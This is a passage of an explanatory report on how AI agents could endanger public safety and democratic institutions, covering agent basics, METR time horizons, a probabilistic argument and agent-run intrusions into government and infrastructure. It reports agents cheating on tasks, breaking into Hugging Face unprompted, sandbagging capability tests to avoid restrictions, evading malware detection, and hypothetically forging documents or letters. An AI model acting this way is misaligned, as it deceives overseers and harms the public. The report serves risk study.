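# Risks to Public Safety and Democratic Institutions from AI Agents

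## What an AI agent is, and what public safety and democratic institutions depend on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, code or email, and that chooses each action based on the results of the last. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and file expense reports. Some researchers fear that agents could endanger public safety, for instance by helping people attack hospitals or power grids, and could weaken democratic institutions such as elections, courts and the offices that apply the law. This fear rests on the idea that agents can quickly and cheaply do a lot of work that used to take people a long time, and that public services have tacitly relied on that work staying slow.

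An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets its task and gives it access to accounts and files. Autonomy is how much an agent does between human decisions. The same software has almost no autonomy when its operator approves every click, and a great deal when the operator reads only the final receipt.

### A permit application, step by step

Suppose a café owner wants a permit to put four tables on the pavement. She gives an agent access to a browser, her email account and a folder of business documents. Her only instruction is to apply for the permit.

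At the centre of the agent is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it can't open a web page or send anything. Developers surround it with other software, which they call a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model the owner's instruction and a list of tools. When the model writes a request to use one (a tool call), the scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Then the model writes again. The application might go like this:

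1. The model writes a plan: find the rules, gather the documents, fill in the form, submit it.
2. It calls the browser to open the city's permit page. The page asks for proof of insurance and a sketch of the seating with measurements.
3. It searches the folder and finds an insurance certificate but no sketch.
4. It emails the owner to ask how wide the pavement is, gets a number back, and runs a few lines of code to draw the sketch.
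5. It fills in the form and submits it. The site returns an error, because the certificate expired last month.
6. It writes to the insurer for a new certificate, attaches that, submits again, and sends the owner the reference number.

The agent had no instructions for an expired certificate, so it had to work out a remedy from the error message. This ability to adapt is most of what makes agents useful, and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, calls it "essential for an agent" in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*. But it also allows an agent to choose a bad remedy. This one could have changed the date on the old certificate, which would have been faster, and nothing in the loop itself prevents that. Whether an agent does so depends on the model's training and on what the scaffold allows the model to access.

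AI agents have been able to fill in forms since at least October 2024, when the AI company Anthropic opened a "computer use" feature to public testing. Scientific American describes an Anthropic video in which the company's Claude model fills out and submits a fictional vendor form.

### Chatbots, bots and feeds

Given the same request, a chatbot would explain the rules and perhaps draft a cover letter, leaving the rest to the café owner. It might run on the same model as the agent, but it lacks the tools and the loop. A scripted bot can submit forms, but it follows a fixed sequence and usually stops at an error its programmer did not foresee. A recommendation algorithm, the kind that picks the next post in a social media feed, affects people without a human in between and optimises for a measurable target such as time spent on the site, but it can only rank posts.

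A system that can take only one kind of action can still contribute to serious harm. Facebook's algorithms had the seemingly benign goal of maximising engagement, and in Myanmar they promoted content hateful towards the Rohingya minority. According to Scientific American, this helped fuel an ethnic cleansing campaign that killed thousands of people.

The borders between these systems are blurry anyway. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the magazine that AI researchers have for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them just very simple ones. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, get round the problem by treating agency as a matter of degree. They name four features that increase it, especially in combination:

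- underspecification, the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

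The café owner's agent has some of each. She told it what result she wanted but not how to get it, it sent the form to the city without anyone reading it first, its goal was to get a reference number, and it needed the sketch before it could submit the form.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. This saves the user from having to specify which papers are relevant, but Chan and colleagues point out that it also takes away the user's ability to do so.

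They also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods with no operator but affect only the product in front of them, so on this account they have autonomy without agency. The danger a system poses therefore depends at least as much on what it can affect as on how autonomous it is.

Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and deploy these systems. Chan and colleagues share this worry but argue that people who rule out agency in advance will not notice when they are handing over control. They still hold humans responsible, and compare the case to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. Both sides want the company to be held responsible for what its software does.

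### How long and how reliably agents work

The best-known yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it has paid skilled people to do the same task against the clock. For each agent it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

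p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The constants a and b come from the agent's results, and the 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

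When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since picked up. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that judgment lags. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

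The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon can also be harder at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

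When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by breaking the rules of the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold.

The bigger doubt is whether METR's results carry over to ordinary work, because its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks from the company's own research. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training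 runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure, which includes his own adjustments, is about 33 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's chart would give. Research at a leading AI company is probably harder than most of what a fraudster needs, so these figures may understate what agents can do elsewhere, but they make it hard to treat METR's horizons as a measure of what agents can do in ordinary work.

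Reliability also matters more to some operators than to others. An attacker who loses little by trying again may accept an agent that usually fails, but a hospital can't. A time horizon also doesn't measure the volume of work an agent can do. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so by its measure writing 5,000 short letters is a task of a few minutes.

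### What has to keep working

Public safety means protecting people from injury, violence, disease and the loss of what they need to live. Democratic institutions are the bodies through which citizens choose a government, instruct it and hold it to account.

| Service or institution | It counts as working when |
|---|---|
| Emergency response | a call reaches a dispatcher and help arrives in time |
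| Policing | officers can stop violence and find out who committed a crime, within the law |
| Health care | patients get the right treatment while it can still help |
| Water | taps deliver water that is safe to drink |
| Power | electricity reaches homes, hospitals and pumps without long gaps |
| Elections | every eligible voter can vote once, and the announced result matches the votes |
| Legislatures | members can learn what the public wants, and can debate and vote free of threats |
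| Administration | officials apply the same rules to every case, on time and with reasons |
| Courts | independent judges decide on genuine evidence, and the parties comply |
| The press | reporters can check and publish what powerful people do, and readers can tell that work from forgeries |

All ten sometimes fail without AI being involved. A failure counts as a risk from agents only if agents cause it, make it more likely or make it worse.

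Public safety services depend on equipment and spare capacity. Pumps, valves and switches are controlled by computers known as operational technology, which is distinct from the office network staff use for email. A dispatcher can take only one call at a time, so a wave of false calls can do harm even if nobody tampers with the equipment.

Democratic institutions depend on knowing who is speaking, how many people are speaking, and which official is responsible for a decision. Some of that knowledge has legal backing, as with the register of voters, but much of it does not. When a planning office gets forty letters about a café's tables, the clerk assumes that about forty people cared enough to spend part of an evening writing. No law guarantees this, and the clerk is relying on the time it takes a person to write a letter.

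### Three routes to harm

Misuse means using an agent to cause harm on purpose, for example by directing it to break into a water company's network. An unauthorised action is one that the agent's operator, or the owner of the system it reached, had not permitted. Changing the date on the café's insurance certificate would be a small example, and the cheating that METR caught is a real one, though it happened in a test. Lawful use at harmful scale causes harm through volume, without bad intent or broken rules. If every business in the city had an agent that filed a well-argued appeal against every decision the business disliked, each appeal would be legitimate, but the appeals office would have a backlog of several years within months.

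The routes are worth distinguishing mainly because their remedies differ. Criminal law and safeguards (the training, filters and access limits meant to stop a model from helping with or committing harmful acts) apply to misuse. Unauthorised action also calls for safeguards, but operators need to grant narrower access and read the logs as well. None of these measures helps with the appeals, for which the office has to change its procedures or hire more staff.

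A vague instruction makes the sorting harder. Suppose the city hesitates to allow the tables, and the owner tells her agent to "get this permit approved". After finding that the office considers public support, the agent sends it 5,000 letters in favour under invented names.

If the owner wanted fake letters, this is misuse. If the letters appal her, it is unauthorised action, because giving an agent a goal doesn't permit every way of reaching it. A client who tells a lawyer to win the case hasn't agreed to bribing the judge. Even if the owner set no limits, the city opened its comment page only to people with a view on the application. Nobody held these 5,000 views, so the letters went beyond what the city had permitted, whatever the owner thinks of them. Most misuse would also count as unauthorised action by that test alone, so intent has to come first. If a person meant the harm, it is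 misuse, and unauthorised action covers the cases where nobody did.

An incident can change from unauthorised action to misuse partway through. If the owner opens the log after 200 letters, sees what the agent is doing and lets it continue, the first 200 letters are unauthorised action and the other 4,800 are misuse.

The case doesn't count as lawful use at harmful scale as long as the names are false. It would count if the agent wrote to 5,000 actual residents, offered each a draft letter, and 900 of them read it, agreed and sent it in. Those letters would express real opinions, but the clerk could no longer take a letter as a sign that someone had spent an evening writing it.

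The owner is not excused under any of the labels. By Chan and colleagues' analogy with hiring, someone who gives an agent a vague instruction and free use of an email account can be negligent without intending fraud. The clerk, though, receives the same 5,000 letters whether the owner planned the fakes, tolerated them or never knew about them, and cannot tell which. An AI swarm (a group of agents that keep lasting personas and coordinate) could make the names even harder to expose. The owner and the company that runs the agent hold all the evidence that would settle what she intended or knew: the instruction, the log, and what she read and when.

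## The argument step by step, and what would count for or against it

The 5,000 letters to the planning office illustrate each step of the argument. They cost an agent's owner almost nothing to produce. Either the owner wanted them or the agent sent them unasked. The clerk assumed that each letter had taken someone an evening to write, and the office had not changed how it weighed letters before these arrived. If any one of these conditions had been missing, most of the harm would have been avoided. Nobody would have written 5,000 letters if they were still expensive to produce, and an agent that stuck to the form would have sent none. A clerk who didn't count letters would not have been misled by them, and an office that already checked names would have thrown them out.

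For public services and democratic institutions in general, the argument has four premises:

1. Cheapness: agents can carry out harmful or disruptive tasks from start to finish far more cheaply than people can.
2. Occurrence: some people will direct agents to do this, or agents will do it unasked.
3. Reliance: institutions rely on such work being costly, on acts being traceable to a person, or on having people involved who can refuse.
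4. Lag: defences and institutions do not adapt in time.

### What each premise claims

How cheap an attack becomes depends heavily on whether AI carries it out from start to finish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025. The attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort, and people stepped in only at critical decision points. If people still do 10–20% of the work, a team can run five to ten intrusions in the time that one used to take. The size of the team still limits the number of attacks, whereas with full automation the only limit is the cost of computing.

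Agents can fail often and still be cheap to use. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. Suppose an agent's attempt at a fraud costs €2 and works one time in fifty, while a person's attempt costs €500 and works half the time. A success then costs €100 with the agent and €1,000 with the person. This comparison assumes that failures don't harm the attacker. If a failed attempt alerts the target or helps the police find the attacker, the agent's unreliability protects people. The price of an agent-run intrusion is therefore good evidence for this premise only if it includes the cost of failures.

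The occurrence premise holds if people use agents to cause harm or if agents cause harm unasked. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers already use AI in cyber operations, so there is little doubt that some people will use agents to cause harm. Until July 2026, the evidence that agents cause harm unasked came mostly from laboratories. That month, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, two OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test used stolen or compromised credentials, without being instructed to, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and look for answers to the test. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly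 secure internal environments. So both kinds of harm occur at least sometimes. Most of the disagreement is about how often agents cause harm unasked, which is still unknown.

Occurrence also has to cover lawful use at harmful scale, such as the flood of legitimate appeals. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, calls such harm systemic because it comes from the actions of many parties, none of which causes it alone.

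The claim about reliance concerns institutions rather than AI, so researchers can check much of it without running an agent. A clerk who counts letters relies on the effort it takes to send each one. An ambulance service relies on traceability when it assumes that few people will make false calls from their own phones. Voters rely on refusal when they trust that an official ordered to strike opponents off the register would say no, resign or call a reporter. The degree of reliance varies a lot. A planning office that bases its decision only on pavement width would reach the same decision however many letters it received, although staff would still have to open them.

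For lag, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a simple notation. They write the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

and the gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international report, thinks that this is happening. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he says that the ability of language models to help hackers has increased far faster than the ability to detect and block such use. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have had plenty of margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. There is also no agreed unit in which to measure either quantity. People who regard AI as a normal technology, one that spreads slowly enough for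 society to adjust, mainly reject this premise.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

The claim that agents threaten public safety and democratic institutions can mean at least three things, and someone with good evidence for the mildest can easily slip into asserting the most severe.

The mildest claim is that there will be more attempted intrusions, frauds and fake campaigns than there would have been without agents, whether or not they succeed. This claim depends on both cheapness and occurrence. Occurrence isn't enough by itself, because a fraudster who switches to an agent and cheats the same twenty people commits no more fraud than before. Reliance and lag hardly matter, since attackers can make more attempts even against a well-defended target.

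A stronger conclusion is that service or trust will measurably decline. For example, ambulances will arrive later, permits will take longer, or fewer people will believe the announced election result. This conclusion also requires reliance, because a flood of mass-produced letters slows an office only if it has to read them. It requires lag too, but only a mild form, since service can suffer all winter even if the office hires enough staff by spring.

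Loss of service is much easier to measure than loss of trust. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes tracking the health of a democracy by measuring electoral integrity and the quality of civic discourse, but concedes that the erosion of civic trust is hard to quantify. Researchers can survey people about whether they trust the vote count. If the share who do falls, the cause might be agents, news stories about agents, or a candidate who claims fraud after every defeat.

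The strongest conclusion is that an institution stops doing its job. For example, emergency calls might regularly fail to reach a dispatcher, or courts might decide cases when they can no longer tell genuine evidence from forgery. This conclusion needs all four premises, and a much stronger version of the premise about lag. Institutions would have to fail to adapt for years, or adapt too late to undo the damage, for instance after the wrong candidate has taken office.

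The WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service shows how much the last two conclusions differ. Bales puts its eventual cost at £92 million, a measurable loss, but the health service went on treating patients. Even if an agent repeated the attack every year, the strongest conclusion might still be false.

Sienicki and Sienicki write about human extinction, a far more extreme outcome than any of these, but their rule for such arguments also applies here. An initial failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the failure to recover each need separate evidence, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others. For example, a demonstration that an agent can break into a water company's office network supports the claim that agents make attacks cheap, but provides no evidence about whether the water supply would fail or how soon engineers could restore it.

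Several smaller losses might also combine into an institutional failure. Bales argues that harms from AI could interact and together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose an election authority's website goes down for an hour, and fake accounts spread a rumour that someone has altered the count. Officials could probably deal with either one alone. If both happen on election night, however, the outage looks like proof of the rumour. An assessment that examines intrusions and fake accounts separately would miss this interaction.

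### Why four likely premises make an uncertain conclusion

Suppose that someone finds each premise 80% likely, and that the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the others. The probability that all four are true is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. A person can therefore believe every step and still think that the conclusion is more likely false than true. The milder conclusions do better, because they need fewer premises. On the same figures, cheapness and occurrence are both true with a probability of 64%, and adding reliance brings it to 51%.

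These steps are probably not independent, though. If agents are cheap, more people will use them, which makes incidents more likely. Rapid progress in AI also makes agents cheaper while leaving institutions less time to adjust. These links would push the figure above 41%. But a wave of incidents frightens governments into acting, and defenders can use the same cheap agents to find and repair weaknesses. Both effects could make institutions less likely to lag, which would lower the figure.

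If we know only that each of the four premises is 80% likely, the probability that all four hold can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how often they fail together. It is 80% if they always fail together. If no two ever fail together, their separate 20% chances of failure add up to 80%, leaving a 20% chance that all four hold.

A better method is to assess each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. Someone might think that cheapness is 80% likely, that occurrence is 95% likely if agents are cheap, that reliance is 80% likely given both, and that lag is 60% likely given the other three, since by then people would have seen a lot of trouble and started responding. Multiplying these made-up figures gives 36%. The total is close to 41%, but this person's doubts are mostly about lag, so more evidence on lag would be more useful than another demonstration that agents can hack.

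The choice of four premises is also somewhat arbitrary. Anyone who split the same argument into eight steps and gave each a probability of 80% would get 17% overall, without having learned anything about the world. Bales notices a similar problem with lists of harms. Disinformation on Monday and disinformation on Tuesday could count as two harms, but that division is neither natural nor useful.

And 41% would only be the probability that this argument holds. Agents could still do serious harm if one of its premises were false. For example, an expensive agent that runs part of a power grid could cause a blackout by mistake, even if harmful work had not become cheap.

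How probable the conclusion has to be depends on what people want to do with it. Bales compares his argument to NASA's studies of how a space mission could fail. Engineers look for failures plausible enough to investigate, and don't need to prove that one will happen. By this standard, even a 20% probability is plenty to justify inspecting the voter register's security, but it would be weak grounds for banning a widely useful product. Bales also deliberately leaves out ways AI could strengthen defence, because he's interested in the worst scenarios. This makes sense when looking for dangers, but an estimate of how likely the harm is has to include those defensive benefits.

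### Observations that would change the assessment

For each premise, it should be possible to name in advance something that would support it and something that would count against it.

| Premise | An observation that would support it | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapness | Agents complete every stage of real frauds or intrusions without help, and each success costs far less than it would with human labour, counting the failures | Criminals have had capable agents for years and still pay people to do most of the stages |
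| Occurrence | Random samples of logs from ordinary use, with safeguards on, contain harmful instructions or unauthorised actions at a rate that adds up to many cases | Independent auditors search large random samples and find almost none, and investigators rarely find an agent behind the cases they solve |
| Reliance | Submissions become cheap, and an office's backlog or error rate rises although the number of people with a real grievance has not | An office receives ten times as many submissions and decides as quickly and as accurately as before |
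| Lag | Successful attacks keep rising for several years after defenders learn of the method | Attempts rise steeply while successful attacks and the time to recover from them stay flat or fall |

The observation against lag would include a rise in incidents, so it would be compatible with the mildest conclusion, but it would count against the strongest one. The number of attacks could reach a record in a year when public services became safer.

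An office could test its reliance on letters without waiting for an attack. It could send itself a thousand invented letters and see whether the staff notice, how long the letters delay everyone else's, and whether any decision changes. It is harder to test whether such attacks are happening, because most of the logs are available only to the companies that run the agents.

### Four kinds of evidence

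The best evidence on whether agents are damaging public services or institutions is a trend in actual harm. Next come a controlled trial of uplift (how much more people achieve with an AI system than with the other means available), a single incident, and a capability test, in that order. The trial and the incident could reasonably swap places, since a trial is better evidence that AI made the difference and an incident is better evidence that something happens outside the laboratory at all.

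Capability tests are the most common type of evidence. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. But finding a vulnerability is only one stage of an attack, and most cyber evaluations test isolated skills. Performance can also drop sharply as problems get harder. Another system placed in the top 3% of a high-school hacking contest but solved no problems in a professional one.

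Testers often switch the safeguards off to learn what a model could do without them. Hindustan Times reports that guardrails were deliberately left out of the test behind the Hugging Face breach. A fraudster who uses the commercial version of a model may face refusals, filters and a closed account, so a test without safeguards can overstate what he could get from it. Such a test is more informative about open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their safeguards are easier to remove.

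Tests can also understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outsiders used better scaffolds to draw greater cyber capabilities from some models than pre-release testing had found. An agent may also get stuck in a test on an obstacle that a human accomplice would have helped it past in a minute.

A clean test result is weaker than it looks too. Suppose a developer runs an agent 300 times and it never does anything harmful. If the true rate of harm per run is r, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no harm is (1 − r)^300. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

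(1 − r)^300 = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. At that rate, a million runs would include nearly 10,000 harmful ones. The true rate may of course be far lower, or even zero, but 300 clean runs can't establish that. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs.

Even this assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. If an agent behaves well because it has recognised a test, running the test three million times won't show how it behaves in use.

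The Hugging Face breach is enough to refute the claim that agents reach outside systems only when people direct them to. But to estimate how often agents do this without direction, we also need to know in how many runs an agent could have done the same thing. One breach in a thousand such runs would call for a very different response from one in a billion.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. The public knows about the intrusion that was 80–90% automated because an AI developer chose to report it. Hiscott and colleagues report that further details of the Hugging Face attack emerged only after the first news of it. A company that searches its logs carefully and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that doesn't search. Counts of disclosed incidents therefore reflect openness as well as danger, and using them to compare companies could penalize those that disclose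 honestly.

Unlike incidents, uplift trials include a comparison with people who work without the AI system. In the best-known trials, one group gets a model and another gets only the internet, and both attempt tasks related to making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier trials found little or no effect, generally not statistically significant, while a more recent one found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help. The earlier trials had few participants, who may not have been typical of the people to worry about, and the results were soon outdated by newer models. Legal limits also often force researchers to use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

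Comparing AI with human persuaders can change what a result means. In one experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda shifted agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, which is less alarming given that real propaganda written by humans shifted it by 23. In another, which used trivia questions, AI systems moved people's beliefs by 17 points and human partners by only 9. A propagandist who gets roughly the same effect for a tiny fraction of the cost still gains a lot, but a trial that measures only persuasion can't show how much money AI saves.

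Researchers also can't rely on users to judge how much AI helps them. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, software developers thought AI was making them more productive, but it had slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks. Criminals who praise their tools in online forums could be making the same mistake. Even a perfect trial can't show how many people want to do harm, or whether their targets will have better defences next year.

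Trends in harm bear most directly on the argument, but they are also the hardest evidence to interpret. Bengio and colleagues quote industry figures showing that identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and ransomware attacks on industrial organisations by 87% in a year. AI may have contributed to these increases, but so may better detection, which makes recorded attacks rise even when actual ones don't. Such figures also can't show how many attacks the same criminals would have carried out without AI.

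The same comparison applies to accidents. Bales notes that accidents already happen without AI, so AI makes things worse only if it causes more harm than the systems it replaces. He describes two ways this could happen. An agent might make more mistakes than people but be used anyway because it's cheaper, or it might make fewer mistakes but cause larger accidents, for instance by bringing down a whole connected system. In the second case, the number of accidents would fall while the total damage grew.

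The choice of denominator can also make the problem look smaller than it is. According to Bengio and colleagues, only around 1% of social media content flagged as misleading is AI-generated. But if most AI-written posts pass for human ones, many of them would never be counted. The figure is good evidence that obvious AI fakes are a small part of known misinformation, but it reveals little about the fakes that nobody recognises.

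The most convincing trend would be a rise in fraud that began after criminals gained access to agents and was larger for the kinds of fraud that agents do well. An equal rise in frauds that still require someone to appear in person would suggest another cause. Checking for this pattern requires several years of consistent records, and Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of scams, blackmail and similar crimes remain limited.

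Governments face what has been called the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive data, they leave people exposed in the meantime. Trends in harm are the last evidence to appear, because the harm has to happen first. Someone who accepts no other evidence has decided, perhaps without meaning to, that institutions should adapt only after the harm is done.

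### The evidence on agents at the start of 2026

Bengio and colleagues provide the closest thing to an official grading of the evidence. More than 100 experts guided their work, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They grade in words rather than numbers, and for attacks and deception they separate whether criminals use AI from whether AI explains the trend:

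| Activity | Trend in 2024–2025 | Evidence that attackers use AI | AI's part in the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | rising | confirmed in real operations | very likely contributed |
| Influence operations (coordinated attempts to change opinion while hiding who is behind them) | sustained at a high level | confirmed in real operations | likely contributed |
| Theft of data and passwords | rising | indications of meaningful help | appears limited, and likely secondary to other causes |
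| Developing attacks | rising | indications of meaningful help | appears to have contributed, but likely secondary to other causes |

These grades are for AI in general. Much of the evidence on phishing and influence operations concerns software that writes text or makes videos, which doesn't have to be an agent. The table is therefore better evidence that such misuse occurs than that it is cheap "from start to finish".

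The grading is more cautious for agents themselves. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attack sequences. The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. It remained uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Unlike attackers, defenders in critical sectors have to know that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, which is difficult without standard quality assurance methods.

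They also concluded that agents were still unreliable enough to pose risks and to limit their use in many settings. Agents' failures can cause harm before anyone can intervene, and existing techniques reduce such failures but do not make agents reliable enough for critical services. However, systematic evaluations of agents' reliability were few and not standardised, and there was little evidence from actual use about failures that arise when several agents interact. On manipulation, they judged that real-world use "is documented but not yet widespread".

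This assessment barely covers reliance. The chapter on systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy, and there is no section on courts, elections or public administration. Bengio and colleagues mention that manipulative content could erode public trust in information, but they don't assess whether a planning office or an electoral authority could cope with large numbers of easily produced submissions. They don't rate this risk, but that is no reason to think it is low.

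Part of the grading is already out of date, because it uses evidence published before December 2025. The finding that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack is hard to maintain after the Hugging Face breach. Bengio and colleagues also judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The breach doesn't clearly contradict that judgment, since people did stop it.

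*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) uses a lower threshold. It applies the term "loss of control" whenever people can't count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Under that definition, stopping one incident is little evidence that people have control, because they must be able to do so reliably. The panel, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established and Bengio co-chairs, finds that the breach combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable.

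## Agents used to attack essential services

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, but people ordered most of the other break-ins that investigators have traced to agents. By November 2026 the targets included operators of critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, telephone and similar systems that a country can't do without for long.

### What agents do in an intrusion and what people still do

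Breaking into a network takes several steps. The attacker picks a target, looks for a way in, gets in, moves from an ordinary account to one with broad privileges, spreads to other machines and copies valuable data. Someone then has to turn the access into money, intelligence or damage.

AI agents can now carry out most of the steps in a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated the work, from reconnaissance to the removal of data, while people set the targets and reviewed the results.

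One group, which Anthropic labels GTG-20006 and links to Russian espionage, had agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until it was no longer detected. The person in charge stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' standing instructions. Defenders used to slow such a group for a while by learning to detect its tools. Anthropic thinks that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders can do this. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

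Criminals work in much the same way. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic notes that the operators often don't understand the systems they have broken into. They give the agent a general goal and let it work out how to achieve it.

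People's time still seems to limit how far these attacks go. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, ran agents against about fifty organisations around the world, including energy and healthcare companies and government agencies, but its members did hands-on work only against victims inside China.

### From the office network to the pumps

A water company's office network runs much the same email, accounting and customer-records software as any other company's, so an attacker who can get into one such network knows most of what is needed to get into the next. Operational technology, which controls physical equipment, is less uniform. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers read sensors and switch equipment such as pumps on and off. The effect of a command depends on which equipment an engineer wired to the controller, perhaps twenty years ago.

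An attacker who has stolen the billing department's passwords still has to find a connection from the office network to the plant's, and a careful company keeps the two separate. The attacker then has to work out what each controller does and cause harm before the staff notice and take over by hand.

AI helps attackers most with the second of these problems, understanding the equipment. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that attackers might once have had to obtain the device or study technical manuals. A model that has read the manuals can greatly shorten that work.

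Controlling a plant is harder than breaching an office, but damaging one by accident may be easier. Sabin (2026) writes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt them. An agent that tries hundreds of things to see what works is therefore a risk to such a network even if it never learns to operate the equipment.

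In January 2026, attackers tried to move from the office systems to the plant systems of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. They used Claude to identify the utility's monitoring interfaces but failed to breach its operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The newsletter *CYBERSECURITY BRIEFING 7 Maggio 2026* (securitybriefing, 2026) reports that the same attackers breached at least nine Mexican government bodies, including tax authorities, civil registries and electoral institutions. They used AI to automate reconnaissance and some of their decisions.

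The same attackers, using the same tools, got into at least nine government bodies but failed to reach the utility's pumps. This is consistent with operational technology being harder to attack, but the evidence comes from only one utility. *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one of the models they used was GPT-4.1, which was no longer OpenAI's best model at the time.

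### Cases from November 2025 to November 2026

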